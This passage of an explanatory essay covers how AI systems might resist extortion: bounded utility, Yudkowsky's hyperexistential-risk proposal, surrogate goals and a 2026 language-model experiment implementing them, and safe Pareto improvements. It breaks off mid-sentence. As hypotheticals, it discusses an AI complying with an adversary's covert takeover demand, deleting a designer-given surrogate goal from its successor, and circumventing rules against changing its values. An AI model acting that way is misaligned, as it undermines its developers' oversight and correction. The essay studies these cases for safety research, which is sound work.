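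But someone could still threaten to take the AI down to zero. In an online discussion of the paper, the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined a foreign adversary who tells the AI to help it secretly take over the world. If the AI refuses, the adversary will attack its data centers and leave it with nothing. If the takeover succeeds, the adversary will keep the AI comfortably funded. This threat is strong even though wealth can't fall below zero here, which gives the utility function a floor as well as a ceiling. The AI would lose almost everything it cares about, and nobody could offer it much more for refusing.

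Thornley accepts that an AI like this can be very sensitive to small risks. One holding $500 is so close to its ceiling that no bonus, however large, would persuade it to propose a plan that it thought had a 0.7% chance of costing it the $500. He still expects it to turn the adversary down, because its developers can also take away its money, and their threat is easier to believe. They watch it closely, control its pay, and can build a record of keeping their word. The adversary's message might be one of the developers' tests. Even if the message is real, the adversary may be unable to tell whether the AI obeyed, and attacking data centers is much harder than stopping a salary.

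On this account, the AI obeys whoever can most reliably make its fate depend on what it does. Suppose it thinks that its developers would catch and penalize a betrayal 60% of the time, and that the adversary would carry out its threat 5% of the time after a refusal and never after compliance. The AI would refuse, but it would comply if it thought the developers would catch and penalize only 2% of betrayals. An AI with bounded utility therefore yields to a threat to push it to the bound when no one is making a more credible threat on the other side.

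An AI is more vulnerable to threats if its utility function has a ceiling but no floor. An appendix to the paper describes a hypothetical AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score *p* is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red, and its utility is 1 − *e*^(−0.01*p*). Blue paperclips can never raise its utility above 1, but 2,000 red ones would lower it to about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of those 2,000 red ones, so anyone with a little red wire could threaten it.

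Thornley answers that this AI would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the AI has already made 394 blue paperclips, a catastrophe of any size is about 98% less bad by its own values. Developers could therefore promise to pay any AI that reports a threat, so that it could buy blue paperclips before the threat was carried out. They might also keep its goals secret, since an adversary can't threaten an AI without knowing what it hates.

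Wei Dai doubted that payment would help much if an adversary could launch a million red paperclips into space and then destroy the world. The adversary would then need very little credibility, as long as the AI thought complying was safer than refusing. Thornley replied that developers could, if necessary, make threats of their own, such as producing a few red paperclips if they caught the AI working for someone else, though he was unsure whether they would find this ethically acceptable. If developers needed such threats to stop the AI from giving in to others, its values would not have made it hard to threaten.

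How much moral harm a limit does depends on what it applies to. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a written character for an AI that is cautious with its own money and computing power but follows a user's attitude to risk when handling the user's. No one is harmed if such an AI cares little about a second million dollars. A limit on how much it cares about human welfare could harm people. Thornley and MacAskill warn companies against combining their proposed utility function with a goal of maximizing welfare. Without a lower limit on that function, such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something even worse.

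### Leaving the worst outcomes out

An AI could not have that motive if its goals did not mark any outcome as worse than extinction. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued for building the first very capable AI systems this way. He used "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AI produces something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

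He gave two reasons. The first is that small errors can have enormous effects. Suppose an AI contains an exact description, *V*, of what humans value, and is built to maximize it. In a badly designed system, one flipped bit might be enough to make it maximize −*V* instead. It would then use a perfect understanding of human values to create the worst possible world. The other reason is extortion. An AI that can identify the worst outcome according to *V*, and is not immune to threats, shows a threatener exactly what to threaten, which makes it more likely that someone will bring about such an outcome.

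Armstrong's floor helps with extortion but not much with sign errors. If the sign of *U*′ flipped, the AI would try to bring about an outcome at *z* or lower, without preferring one to another, and even *z* is worse than extinction.

Yudkowsky briefly considered having the AI rank a harmless decoy outcome as the worst. He thought a deeper solution was to build an AI that doesn't represent human values in full, and especially not the parts that identify things people dislike more than death. This AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators have approved. It would need no description of terrible suffering to avoid causing it, because it would avoid unapproved effects in general. If the sign of its utility function flipped, it might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to torture them.

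He didn't think designers could keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. With ordinary catastrophes, he thought, preventing such errors may be the best anyone can do. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target that an AI would have to aim at specifically, so designers can stay well away from them.

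An early AI should therefore not set out to learn human values in general. Yudkowsky suggested that it might learn from labeled examples if the labelers gave death and everything worse the same label, "bad". He warned that the AI might still work out the differences between these outcomes in a way that affected its goals.

A reader of Arbital, the website that published the proposal, wondered how anyone could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, one has to compare it with being in pain. The difficulty is clear with today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about suffering. Developers could at most hope to keep the distinction between what people value and disvalue out of the AI's goals. The AI would still have the knowledge, which could be misused through a threat or an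 error.

Another reader objected that an AI forced to choose between human extinction and something worse would have no preference between them. The same problem could arise in ordinary cases. If a patient in agony begged to die, the AI would refuse because it could not rank death as the lesser evil. The reader conceded that the importance of this problem depends on how often such choices arise. People could keep these decisions for themselves if the AI only carried out limited tasks, but an AI that ran hospitals or fought wars would face them regularly and would need the distinction that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out.

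His proposal also leaves threats to kill people as strong as ever. Threatening torture would influence the AI no more than threatening death, so a threatener might threaten only death, which would do less harm if the threat were carried out. But the AI's operators would still know that some things are worse than death, and a threatener could make its demands to them instead.

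## Surrogate goals that draw threats to a harmless target

Yudkowsky considered a harmless decoy only as a quick patch, but other researchers have developed the idea into a separate proposal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of work on the subject, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in 2016, in unpublished work at the center. Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently. Oesterheld later generalized it into a theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every party at least as well off.

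### The platinum sphere

Suppose Bob wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Alice can extort him by threatening to kill him. In Baumann's example, someone in this position comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob now maximizes *U* + *V*, where *U* is his original utility function and *V* represents his dislike of the sphere. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere unless he pays. If he refuses and she makes it, he is still alive and the sphere harms no one.

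Bob is as easy to extort as before. Under his new values the sphere would be horrendous, so he pays to prevent it as readily as he once paid to save his life. Baumann wants this because of how threateners would react if Bob became less profitable.

In the example with the button, Alice spends $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 in savings if he won't pay her $1,000. Suppose Bob starts to dislike Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as he dislikes losing his savings, and that he complies half the time whichever she threatens. Alice makes $250 on average either way. When she threatens his savings, Bob loses $5,500 on average, $500 of it in payments and $5,000 in destroyed savings. When she threatens to burn her own money instead, he loses only the $500 in payments.

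If Bob minds the two events equally, however, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent could also become less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. But some threateners will overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and will then face an agent that refuses more often than it used to. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* instead has the agent care slightly more about the new goal. Suppose a threat to burn $499 would move Bob as much as a threat that costs Alice $500 to carry out. Alice should then threaten to burn the money, because she saves a dollar whenever he refuses.

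### Choosing a decoy

Baumann picked such an odd object so that the new goal would rarely interfere with the old ones. Platinum spheres of exactly that size almost never turn up, so Bob can live as he always did until someone threatens him. He could also make the goal dormant, so that he would object to a sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat. But then he would have to tell threats from ordinary offers, which can be hard, as in Nozick's example of the slave owner.

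The new goal must also be independent of the old ones. If Bob chose the prevention of murder as his surrogate goal, Alice could threaten the new goal and an old one at once by threatening to murder him. Even with the sphere, she might threaten both to make it and to kill him, to make her threat as large as possible. Baumann therefore suggests a dislike that grows without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that Alice can make a larger threat by adding platinum. If Bob instead minded every sphere as much as the deaths of 1,000 hens, Alice would have to go back to threatening hens to make a worse threat.

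The decoy also works less well if the threat to make it is much harder or much easier to carry out than the original threat. A solid platinum sphere of this size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so a robber with a gun would find it much easier to shoot Bob. If the decoy threat is too easy or carries too little risk, Bob attracts more threats. For example, someone unwilling to risk a murder charge could still threaten to make a sphere, which is legal.

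Baumann wants the surrogate goal to leave threateners about as well off as before. If it left them worse off, they might punish Bob for adopting it, to discourage others from doing the same. They would have to target his life or savings, which are what he cares about while he is still deciding. This is Baumann's main reason for not choosing a decoy that nobody could afford to attack. But the cost of an attack can change, since better mining could make platinum cheap. He suggests that an agent might need a rule that picks a different surrogate goal in each set of circumstances, always about as hard to attack as the original.

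Bob's family complicates this further. Suppose his wife and his brother would each pay $1,000 to save his life, as he would. If all three adopt different surrogate goals, Alice can get at most $1,000 by threatening any one of these, but threatening to kill Bob could still get her $3,000. If they all adopt the sphere as their surrogate goal, she can use it to threaten all three. But a cousin who cares only a little about Bob would be unwise to adopt it too, because he would then face threats that previously had nothing to do with him. Baumann proposes that people's surrogate goals be as similar to each other as their original goals are. He doesn't know how a large population could coordinate on this, and individuals might cheat by choosing rarer surrogate goals that fewer people threaten.

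### Getting others to believe it

Alice chooses her threat according to what she thinks Bob cares about. If he only pretends to dread the sphere and she believes him, she threatens him with the sphere and he can safely refuse. If she realizes he is pretending, she threatens his life. If he really does come to dread the sphere but fails to convince her, he is no worse off than before, because he still values his life and responds to death threats as he always did. Partly for this reason, Baumann thinks adding a surrogate goal is probably safer than replacing an original one.

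Once Bob dreads the sphere, he has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, since telling people invites them to threaten him with it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

His *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes a conflict between making the new goal credible and keeping it from interfering with other goals. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Someone who goes to great lengths to avoid death evidently wants to live. But Bob picked the sphere so that he would never have to act on that goal, so his behavior gives no sign that he cares about it. He could spend money on preventing spheres to prove his sincerity, but he would then have less for everything else.

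People also rely on what they know about human beings in general. In a fist fight, your opponent assumes you would hate a punch in the face, because everyone does, and won't believe that you would mind a light tap on the chest more. Most of the population might have to adopt this surrogate goal together before anyone took it seriously. Even then, the tap would be a poor substitute for the punch, because a punch can knock you out and stop you from fighting back. Baumann thinks this need for coordination may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals in practice.

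He is more hopeful about AI systems. Developers might make a system's goals visible to everyone or give it a surrogate goal from the start, and a threatener might be able to check the system's goals by running a faithful simulation of it.

### When Alice knows more than Bob

Bob might convince everyone that he has a surrogate goal and still fail to draw threats to it, because he has misjudged the threatener's payoff from carrying them out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case in which only the threatener, Alice, knows her payoffs. Let *T* be the harm to Bob if Alice carries out a threat against his original goal, θₒ her payoff from carrying out that threat, and θₛ her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. Both payoffs are usually negative, though a gangster who gains respect by keeping his word might have a positive one. Alice threatens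 the surrogate goal if θₛ is greater than θₒ.

If *p* is the probability that she carries out her threat, the surrogate goal saves Bob on average

*p* × *T* × P(θₛ > θₒ),

where the last term is the probability that the surrogate goal is the better target. Bob can raise that probability by choosing something cheaper to attack. But Alice then has less to lose if he refuses, so she can hold out for a larger payment.

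To measure this second effect, Baumann assumes that the two settle on the Nash bargaining solution. Let α, between 0 and 1, stand for how credible the threat is, and let θ be Alice's payoff from carrying it out. If Bob pays *R*, he gains α*T* − *R* compared with having no deal, and Alice gains *R* − αθ. The product of these gains is largest when

*R* = α(*T* + θ)/2.

So each dollar that Alice saves by attacking the surrogate goal instead of the original raises Bob's payment by α/2 dollars. On average he pays an extra

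α × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)]/2,

where E stands for the average over everything Alice might privately know.

Baumann works out the case where both payoffs follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. For illustration, suppose *T* is $10,000, *p* is 5%, α is 0.2 and the standard deviation is $1,000.

| How much cheaper the surrogate goal is to attack, on average | Chance that Alice threatens it | Harm avoided | Extra payments | Net gain to Bob |
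|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $250 | $56 | $194 |
| $1,000 | 76% | $380 | $120 | $260 |
| $2,000 | 92% | $461 | $205 | $256 |
| $3,000 | 98% | $492 | $301 | $191 |

If the two threats take equal resources on average, half of Alice's threats still target Bob's original goal. He can draw nearly all of them to the decoy only by making himself noticeably more profitable to threaten. Without private information, a slight increase would be enough. If Alice carried out only 0.5% of her threats, the harm avoided would be a tenth as large, and the surrogate goal would leave Bob worse off in every row.

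The harm avoided grows in proportion to *T*, while the extra payments don't depend on it. Surrogate goals therefore look most worthwhile against the worst threats, as Baumann also concludes.

Alice may be uncertain as well. She knows from long experience that people fear death, but she can only guess how much Bob dreads a sphere. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), Baumann supposes that her estimate of how vulnerable each goal is follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In one of his cases, threatening a goal with vulnerability *x* is worth 1 − 1/*x* to her. She does very badly if the goal turns out to have almost no hold on Bob, and gains little extra if it has an enormous one. She then threatens the surrogate goal only if

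μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μₒ − σₒ²/2,

where μ is the average of the logarithm and σ its standard deviation. Suppose she is certain about Bob's fear of death, so that σₒ is zero. If σₛ is 1, her middle estimate of the surrogate goal's vulnerability has to be 65% above that of the original. If σₛ is 2, it has to be more than seven times as high.

Bob would have to become far easier to extort to make up for her doubts, and he might not be able to. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners are like this, and one who enjoys risk might even prefer the more uncertain target.

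### Would an agent delete its decoy?

Yudkowsky's decoy was a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. He imagined adding a term *W* to an AI's values *V* so that the AI would regard the existence of such a paper as the worst possible outcome. If an error then reversed the AI's values, it would cover the universe with these papers, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to write the number down instead of threatening the things the AI values under *V*.

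He argued on Arbital that this would fail because the AI could reason about *W* just as its designers had. Only the AI's own hatred of such papers is likely to bring them into existence, so the surest way to prevent them is to stop hating them. The AI would therefore leave *W* out when it designed its successor. Bob could reason the same way about his sphere. Baumann adds that Bob might instead protect the sphere with a second surrogate goal, which would then need protecting too.

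Yudkowsky's patch was to pick an event, *W*, that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. An AI that stopped hating *W* would let it happen, which would be a disaster by the AI's present values. Designers would have to weight *W* so that the AI put only a little effort into easy ways of preventing it and didn't neglect everything else. This effort might also help to convince threateners that the AI really cared about *W*.

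But the patch works only if the AI expects few threats to be carried out. Suppose the event would happen once by accident, and threateners would cause it ten times if the AI kept disvaluing it. By its present values, the AI would still do better to delete *W* and accept the one accident.

Baumann doesn't think the objection is fatal. He suggests that an agent could care about keeping its new values for their own sake, or have a rule against changing them. A commenter on his post replied that an agent with such a rule would look for ways around it. It might change its decision-making to resist extortion, or even end its own existence to stop attracting threats. Baumann also points out that potential threateners might punish an agent for deleting the goal, since that would improve its bargaining position unfairly.

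His best answer may be that some agents wouldn't need a new goal. An agent that follows updateless decision theory works out which policy would serve its values best and then acts on that policy in every situation. If the best policy is to respond to sphere threats as though the sphere were terrible, the agent will do so, and it has no extra goal to delete. But this agent is in the same position as Parfit's man with the coconut, because when Alice makes her demand, it hands over $1,000 to prevent something it doesn't mind.

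### The temptation to refuse

Surrogate goals work as intended only if Bob gives in as often as he would have if nobody had ever thought of them. But once refusing does him no real harm, he would like his representative to refuse more often. He might give it secret instructions, or pick a tougher negotiator without quite admitting to himself why. Vojta Kovarik, who set out several objections to surrogate goals in 2021, thought this temptation was the main problem. DiGiovanni compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

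Kovarik gives the example of bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. If the bandits use real weapons, the merchant's payoff is 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. Suppose the caravan promises to treat harmless weapons exactly as it treats real ones, and some bandits switch to them. Against these bandits, the merchant's payoff is 4 if the caravan gives in and 9 if it resists. Once more than half of the bandits have switched, the merchant does best by ordering the caravan always to resist. Bandits then gain nothing from harmless weapons and have reason to go back to real ones. This can happen without anyone planning it, because if some caravans happen to resist more than others, their owners will prosper and the habit will spread.

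Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann were well aware of this requirement. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, he agreed there would be a problem if he planned to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and meanwhile made many decisions differently because he expected surrogate goals to protect him. But he thought some realistic situations avoid this problem. An agent that changes its values right away will make all its later decisions with the new values, so it will dread the sphere whenever it considers refusing.

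He also suggested that two parties to a dispute could each send a lawyer and sign a contract that pays the lawyers as if the harmless outcomes were as bad as the harmful ones. Bob's lawyer would know that Bob didn't care about the sphere, but the lawyer would lose money if Alice made it, so he would have good reason to ignore Bob even if Bob begged him never to give in. Oesterheld conceded that Bob might hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with.

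Kovarik accepted that surrogate goals would work in some settings, but he expected the important cases to look more like the caravans, with many institutions sending out AI agents and the more aggressive agents winning. In the discussion that followed, he said he could see how an agent might commit to treating harmless and real threats alike, but not how it could commit to giving in as often as it would have if harmless threats had never existed, because a world without them might have a very different history.

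That seems to be the harder promise to make, and threateners need it before they can safely switch. It may help if the agent adopts its surrogate goal first and only then decides how hard to bargain, because it then makes that decision with something to lose. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only in this order. If so, they would not help an agent that had already bound itself to a demand.

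### Caring about something worthless

Surrogate goals require a smaller moral sacrifice than Stoic detachment or Armstrong's floor. Bob loves his children as much as ever and still minds the death of every hen. The hens gain the most, because when Bob refuses Alice's demand, she makes spheres instead of hurting them. If he simply ignored threats, the hens would still be hurt whenever Alice carried one out.

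A surrogate goal could make large-scale threats far less harmful when they are carried out. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources could make the future worse than nothing. If those resources went into platinum spheres instead, the future would lose only 1% of its value, however heavily bads are weighted relative to goods.

But Alice still extorts her $1,000 half the time and can spend it on things that Bob thinks are terrible. Baumann acknowledges this and says the problem needs further work. He also suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying measures that threateners would resent, such as a firm policy of never giving in, so that any punishment for those measures is aimed at the surrogate goal.

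Bob's dislike of the sphere also has to be sincere, so unless it is dormant, he will give up real goods to prevent a sphere that nobody intended as a threat. If a sculptor were casting a sphere of exactly the wrong size, Bob might let a thousand hens die to stop her. A person who dreaded the sphere as much as death would also suffer horribly when Alice made it, so it wouldn't be completely harmless.

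Baumann considers a bolder version in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something that is good by the agent's original values. Bob might come to dread Alice paying for a new hospital. If she threatened to pay for one and carried out the threat, the world would be better off. This goal would certainly have to be dormant, or Bob would try to stop hospitals from being built. Baumann calls the idea especially brittle.

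He doubts that people could easily change their values in any of these ways, though he thinks a society might manage to instill a fairly arbitrary goal in its children. As a debatable parallel, he mentions how strongly people react to the burning of flags and holy books, which might stand in for the success of a country or a religion. People have killed over such insults, so teaching children to care that much about a harmless object would be risky.

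An owner who delegates to an AI agent can avoid part of this drawback by keeping his own values and having only the agent treat the harmless event as terrible. Oesterheld and colleagues have had some success getting language models to respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats.

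## A test of surrogate goals in language models

In their 2026 experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues used preventing money from being burned as the surrogate goal. If someone threatens to burn $100 of his own money unless an AI agent's user gives in, the agent should respond exactly as it would if he threatened to spend $100 on hurting the user. He then loses nothing by making the harmless threat instead of the harmful one.

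### ScamCo and the restaurant

The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its online directory. Each scenario has three versions. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread rumors about the restaurant that would cost it a stated sum. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. In the third, it makes a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

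The agent has to take a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same amount on causing harm. In an example the team wrote for GPT-4 to imitate, an airline threatens to cancel a route unless Miami's airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Canceling would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million, a harm-to-cost ratio of 65. If the airline threatened to burn $100,000 instead, the airport's agent should respond as though $6.5 million were at stake.

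In early trials, some models refused nearly every threat, and a model that always refuses treats all threats alike even without a surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The team suspected that this was because threats in the models' training text are rarely pointless. If someone threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread unless he gets $100, he probably has some reason to think his target would mind. So the team told the models to act only for the user, to give in to severe and credible threats, and to ignore threats that would not hurt the user. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can treat two threats alike, but not how readily it would give in without these instructions.

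### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method was a long prompt that explained the purpose of surrogate goals, with instructions to treat a threat to burn $1,000 the same as a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. The model was to behave as usual in every other situation.

The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. The team trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 69 of the scenarios and kept 32 for testing. In one version, they collected GPT-3.5's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers when someone threatened to burn money. In another, they used answers from the more powerful GPT-4, discarding some so that the share of answers giving in to the threat matched GPT-3.5's usual rate. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers.

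The third method split the work into three steps, each in a separate conversation with the model:

1. The model checks whether someone is threatening to burn his own banknotes.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario, replacing the burning with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. It reads the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

For example, a best-selling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless his publisher adds $300,000 to his promotion budget. In the rewritten version, he threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost him $500,000. The fourth method was the same, except that the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

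### Measuring the match

Let *p*ₒ be the probability that the original model gives in to an ordinary threat, and *p*ₛ the probability that the modified model gives in to the matching threat to burn money. The main measure of success was the average of

(*p*ₛ − *p*ₒ)²

over all the scenarios, where zero is a perfect match. Comparing overall rates would not have been enough. A model might give in to ScamCo's rumors but not to the airline, and then do the reverse when both threatened to burn money. Its overall rate would stay the same, but the airline would have gained a threat that works.

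A score of 0.001 could mean that the two probabilities differ by about 3 percentage points in every scenario, or that they differ by 10 points in a tenth of the scenarios and match in the rest.

The team estimated each probability from only 20 answers, so the estimates are noisy. If a model really gives in to both threats half the time, the two observed rates will still typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The team corrected for this by subtracting the amount chance is expected to add, so a corrected score can fall slightly below zero when the match is very good.

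### Results

The last column of the table covers scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. It gives the approximate change in how often the model acted to save the money.

| Method | Match on threats to burn money | Effect on ordinary threats | Handling of pointless threats | Change when money burns without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Large | Varied between models | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
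| Fine-tuning | Best | None detected | Generally good | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | None detected | Good | 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning's narrow lead over the three-step method is weak evidence that it works better. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 to respond to threats, and the same model often refused to do the rewriting that the three-step method needs, possibly because it requires composing a realistic threat. That left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The evidence that the simple prompt works poorly is stronger, since it did much worse than the alternatives on every model tested.

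The team used pointless threats to check whether a model had learned to take threats to burn money seriously or was just ignoring what people threatened to do. At first, some models interpreted "burning money" as wasting it, so they also gave in to threats to waste money in other ways. The team had to specify that it meant setting fire to banknotes.

### When money burns without a threat

An agent that disliked burning money might waste its user's resources campaigning against an artist who burned banknotes to protest capitalism. To check for this, the team generated 1,216 scenarios with no threat in them. In 950 of these, money was at risk by accident, and in the other 266, someone planned to burn it, usually as performance art. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash.

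The team thought the change of more than 10 points under the simple prompt without written reasoning would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The 9-point change after fine-tuning is also large for an agent that was supposed to behave as before. But few real decisions involve burning banknotes, and the measure doesn't show whether an agent has become too eager or less willing to put out fires.

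The team also tested whether the added goal made models worse at other tasks, using 570 general knowledge questions, 350 mathematics problems and 164 programming tasks. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse, mainly because it more often refused to answer, but did not lower the scores of GPT-4, a model of similar ability.

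Tests of truthfulness and stated attitudes gave similar results. The simple prompt lowered a few models' truthfulness scores. The attitude test measured whether models agreed with statements on topics such as wanting power or influence. The three-step method didn't change their answers, but models refused to answer so often that only 197 of about 2,200 statements could be compared.

### Why the last step hides the goal

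The simple prompt gives a model conflicting instructions to ignore any threat that would not hurt its user and to treat a harmless threat as a harmful one. The prompt gives the second instruction priority, but it also explains that a surrogate goal is something one wouldn't otherwise care about. A model trying to help its user then has a good reason to refuse the threatener's demand, because nothing bad will happen to the user if it does. For the same reason, Kovarik's merchant was tempted to order his caravans to resist.

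In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision is never told that the threat was harmless. It reads that ScamCo will spread rumors about David's restaurant, and it weighs that harm as it normally would. The model can therefore do its best for its user and still give in at the right rate, whereas Oesterheld's lawyer had to be paid to ignore his client's real interests.

Hiding ScamCo's original message from the model is easy when the model answers one question about a few paragraphs of text. It would be harder with an agent that reads its user's email and searches the web before deciding, since the agent might find the message. The agent could also make mistakes by acting on the false version, such as warning David's customers about rumors that nobody intended to spread.

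Fine-tuning hides less from the model, which still reads that ScamCo will burn its money but has learned to respond as it would to an ordinary threat. The team admits that this trains the model to give somewhat unnatural answers.

### A new value or an imitation?

An agent that really hated to see money burn would hate it even when nobody was making a threat. By that standard, the three-step system has hardly acquired a new value, since its behavior changed least outside threats. The software around the model translates one kind of threat into another, so the model itself needs no particular attitude to burning money and has none.

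Imitating a surrogate goal may be enough to deflect threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy of giving in to harmless threats as often as to equally credible harmful ones "concession equivalence", and notes that an agent can follow it without broadly changing its preferences. Imitation also avoids the worry that an agent would delete its surrogate goal to protect what that goal had made it care about, because the model has no such goal.

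But the user could delete the translation step, since he loses nothing when ScamCo burns its money. A threatener would need to know that the software was still running and that the user couldn't switch it off when a threat arrived. The three-step system's instructions are in plain English, so an outsider could read them. Values trained into a model's parameters are harder to inspect, although an outsider with a copy of the model could test how it responds.

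A real change of values might still be more convincing if the agent then made all the decisions itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question whether other parties could simply verify that a developer had given its AI a surrogate goal and handed over control.

If some doubt remains, the agent can compensate threateners for it by giving in to harmless threats that cost less to carry out. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob's agent, which gives in half the time, so that threatening to use her $500 button earns her $250 on average. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent secretly refuses all threats to burn money, she expects it to give in to them only 45% of the time. Let *c* be the amount she threatens to burn. The harmless threat is at least as good for her if

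450 − 0.55*c* ≥ 250,

so *c* can be at most about $363. The agent would have to take a threat to burn $363 as seriously as the $500 button. With a 30% chance of secret refusal, the figure falls to about $153. At 50% it reaches zero, and no discount can persuade her to switch.

The discount can also give Alice more reason to threaten Bob in the first place. If her 10% suspicion is unfounded, threatening to burn $363 actually earns her about $318 on average instead of $250. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the case without a discount, where any doubt would lead a threatener to choose the harmful threat.

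### What remains untested

The models were already old when the paper came out in April 2026. The team had done its fine-tuning two years earlier, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from about the same time. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better or be more likely to detect that someone has rewritten a scenario, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes early work on a different question, whether models will make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) is a guide to extending that work. Progress is slow partly because the field has the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time researchers, by the Center on Long-Term Risk's estimate.

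The experiment tested whether an agent responds to both kinds of threat in the same way. Nobody in it chose which threat to make, so it did not test whether threateners would notice the agent responding this way, believe it and switch threats. The team suggests future studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The scenarios also made translation fairly easy. Before anyone makes a threat, David's scenario mentions what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumors, which gives the model a strong hint about what to substitute for the burning. A real threatener might give no hint. He might also argue that burning money is terrible for the economy, or speak so indirectly that the agent doesn't recognize a threat. The team wrote variations like these but did not use them in the published results.

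A harmless threat, such as a threat to burn money, may have no obvious counterpart among ordinary threats when more people are involved. If carrying out an ordinary threat against one company would involve a second company in the dispute, burning money might not. The agent would then have to decide whether to respond to the threat to burn money as though the second company were involved.

The models could only give in or refuse, but real targets often have other options. A politician threatened with negative advertisements might refuse and run positive ones to limit the damage. If his opponent instead threatens to burn the advertising budget, there would be no damage to limit, and it is unclear how he would treat the two threats alike. He could buy the positive advertisements anyway, which would waste his money, or refuse without buying them, which would make refusing cheaper than before.

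## Agreements that make conflict less harmful for both sides

A target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, but two rivals can also agree in advance on a less destructive way to settle their disputes. Armies have sometimes sent out one champion each and accepted the result of the duel. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions this as a precedent and suggests that AI systems could simulate a war and accept the outcome instead of fighting a real one.

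The larger army may have the worse swordsman, and would then prefer a battle to a duel. Dividing what the two sides are fighting over has a similar problem. If each side expects the other to back down, there may be no division that both would accept, and each has reason to exaggerate its confidence to get a bigger share. Some agreements avoid this problem because they don't change each side's chances of getting its way, only how much harm the conflict does.

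### A desert with oil

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If both raise armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
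|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country raises an army, the payoffs are the same, except that when both make competing demands, they don't go to war and each gets 1. But both will raise armies, because a country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which loses 5.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts, without knowing what the commission will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments forbid armies and reward their commissions as though two competing demands still meant war. A commission that demands the desert still risks the same penalty, so it should make the demand in the same circumstances as before. But if both commissions demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of going to war.

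The parliaments don't need to know how likely this is. Suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the only equilibrium in which both behave alike. War would then break out one time in sixteen, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, the change would raise it from −3 to 1. If one of them always backed down, the change would make no difference.

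Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call theirs safe because it is certain to leave nobody worse off, and not merely likely to. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game *G*, which nobody may be able to predict. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every party *i*,

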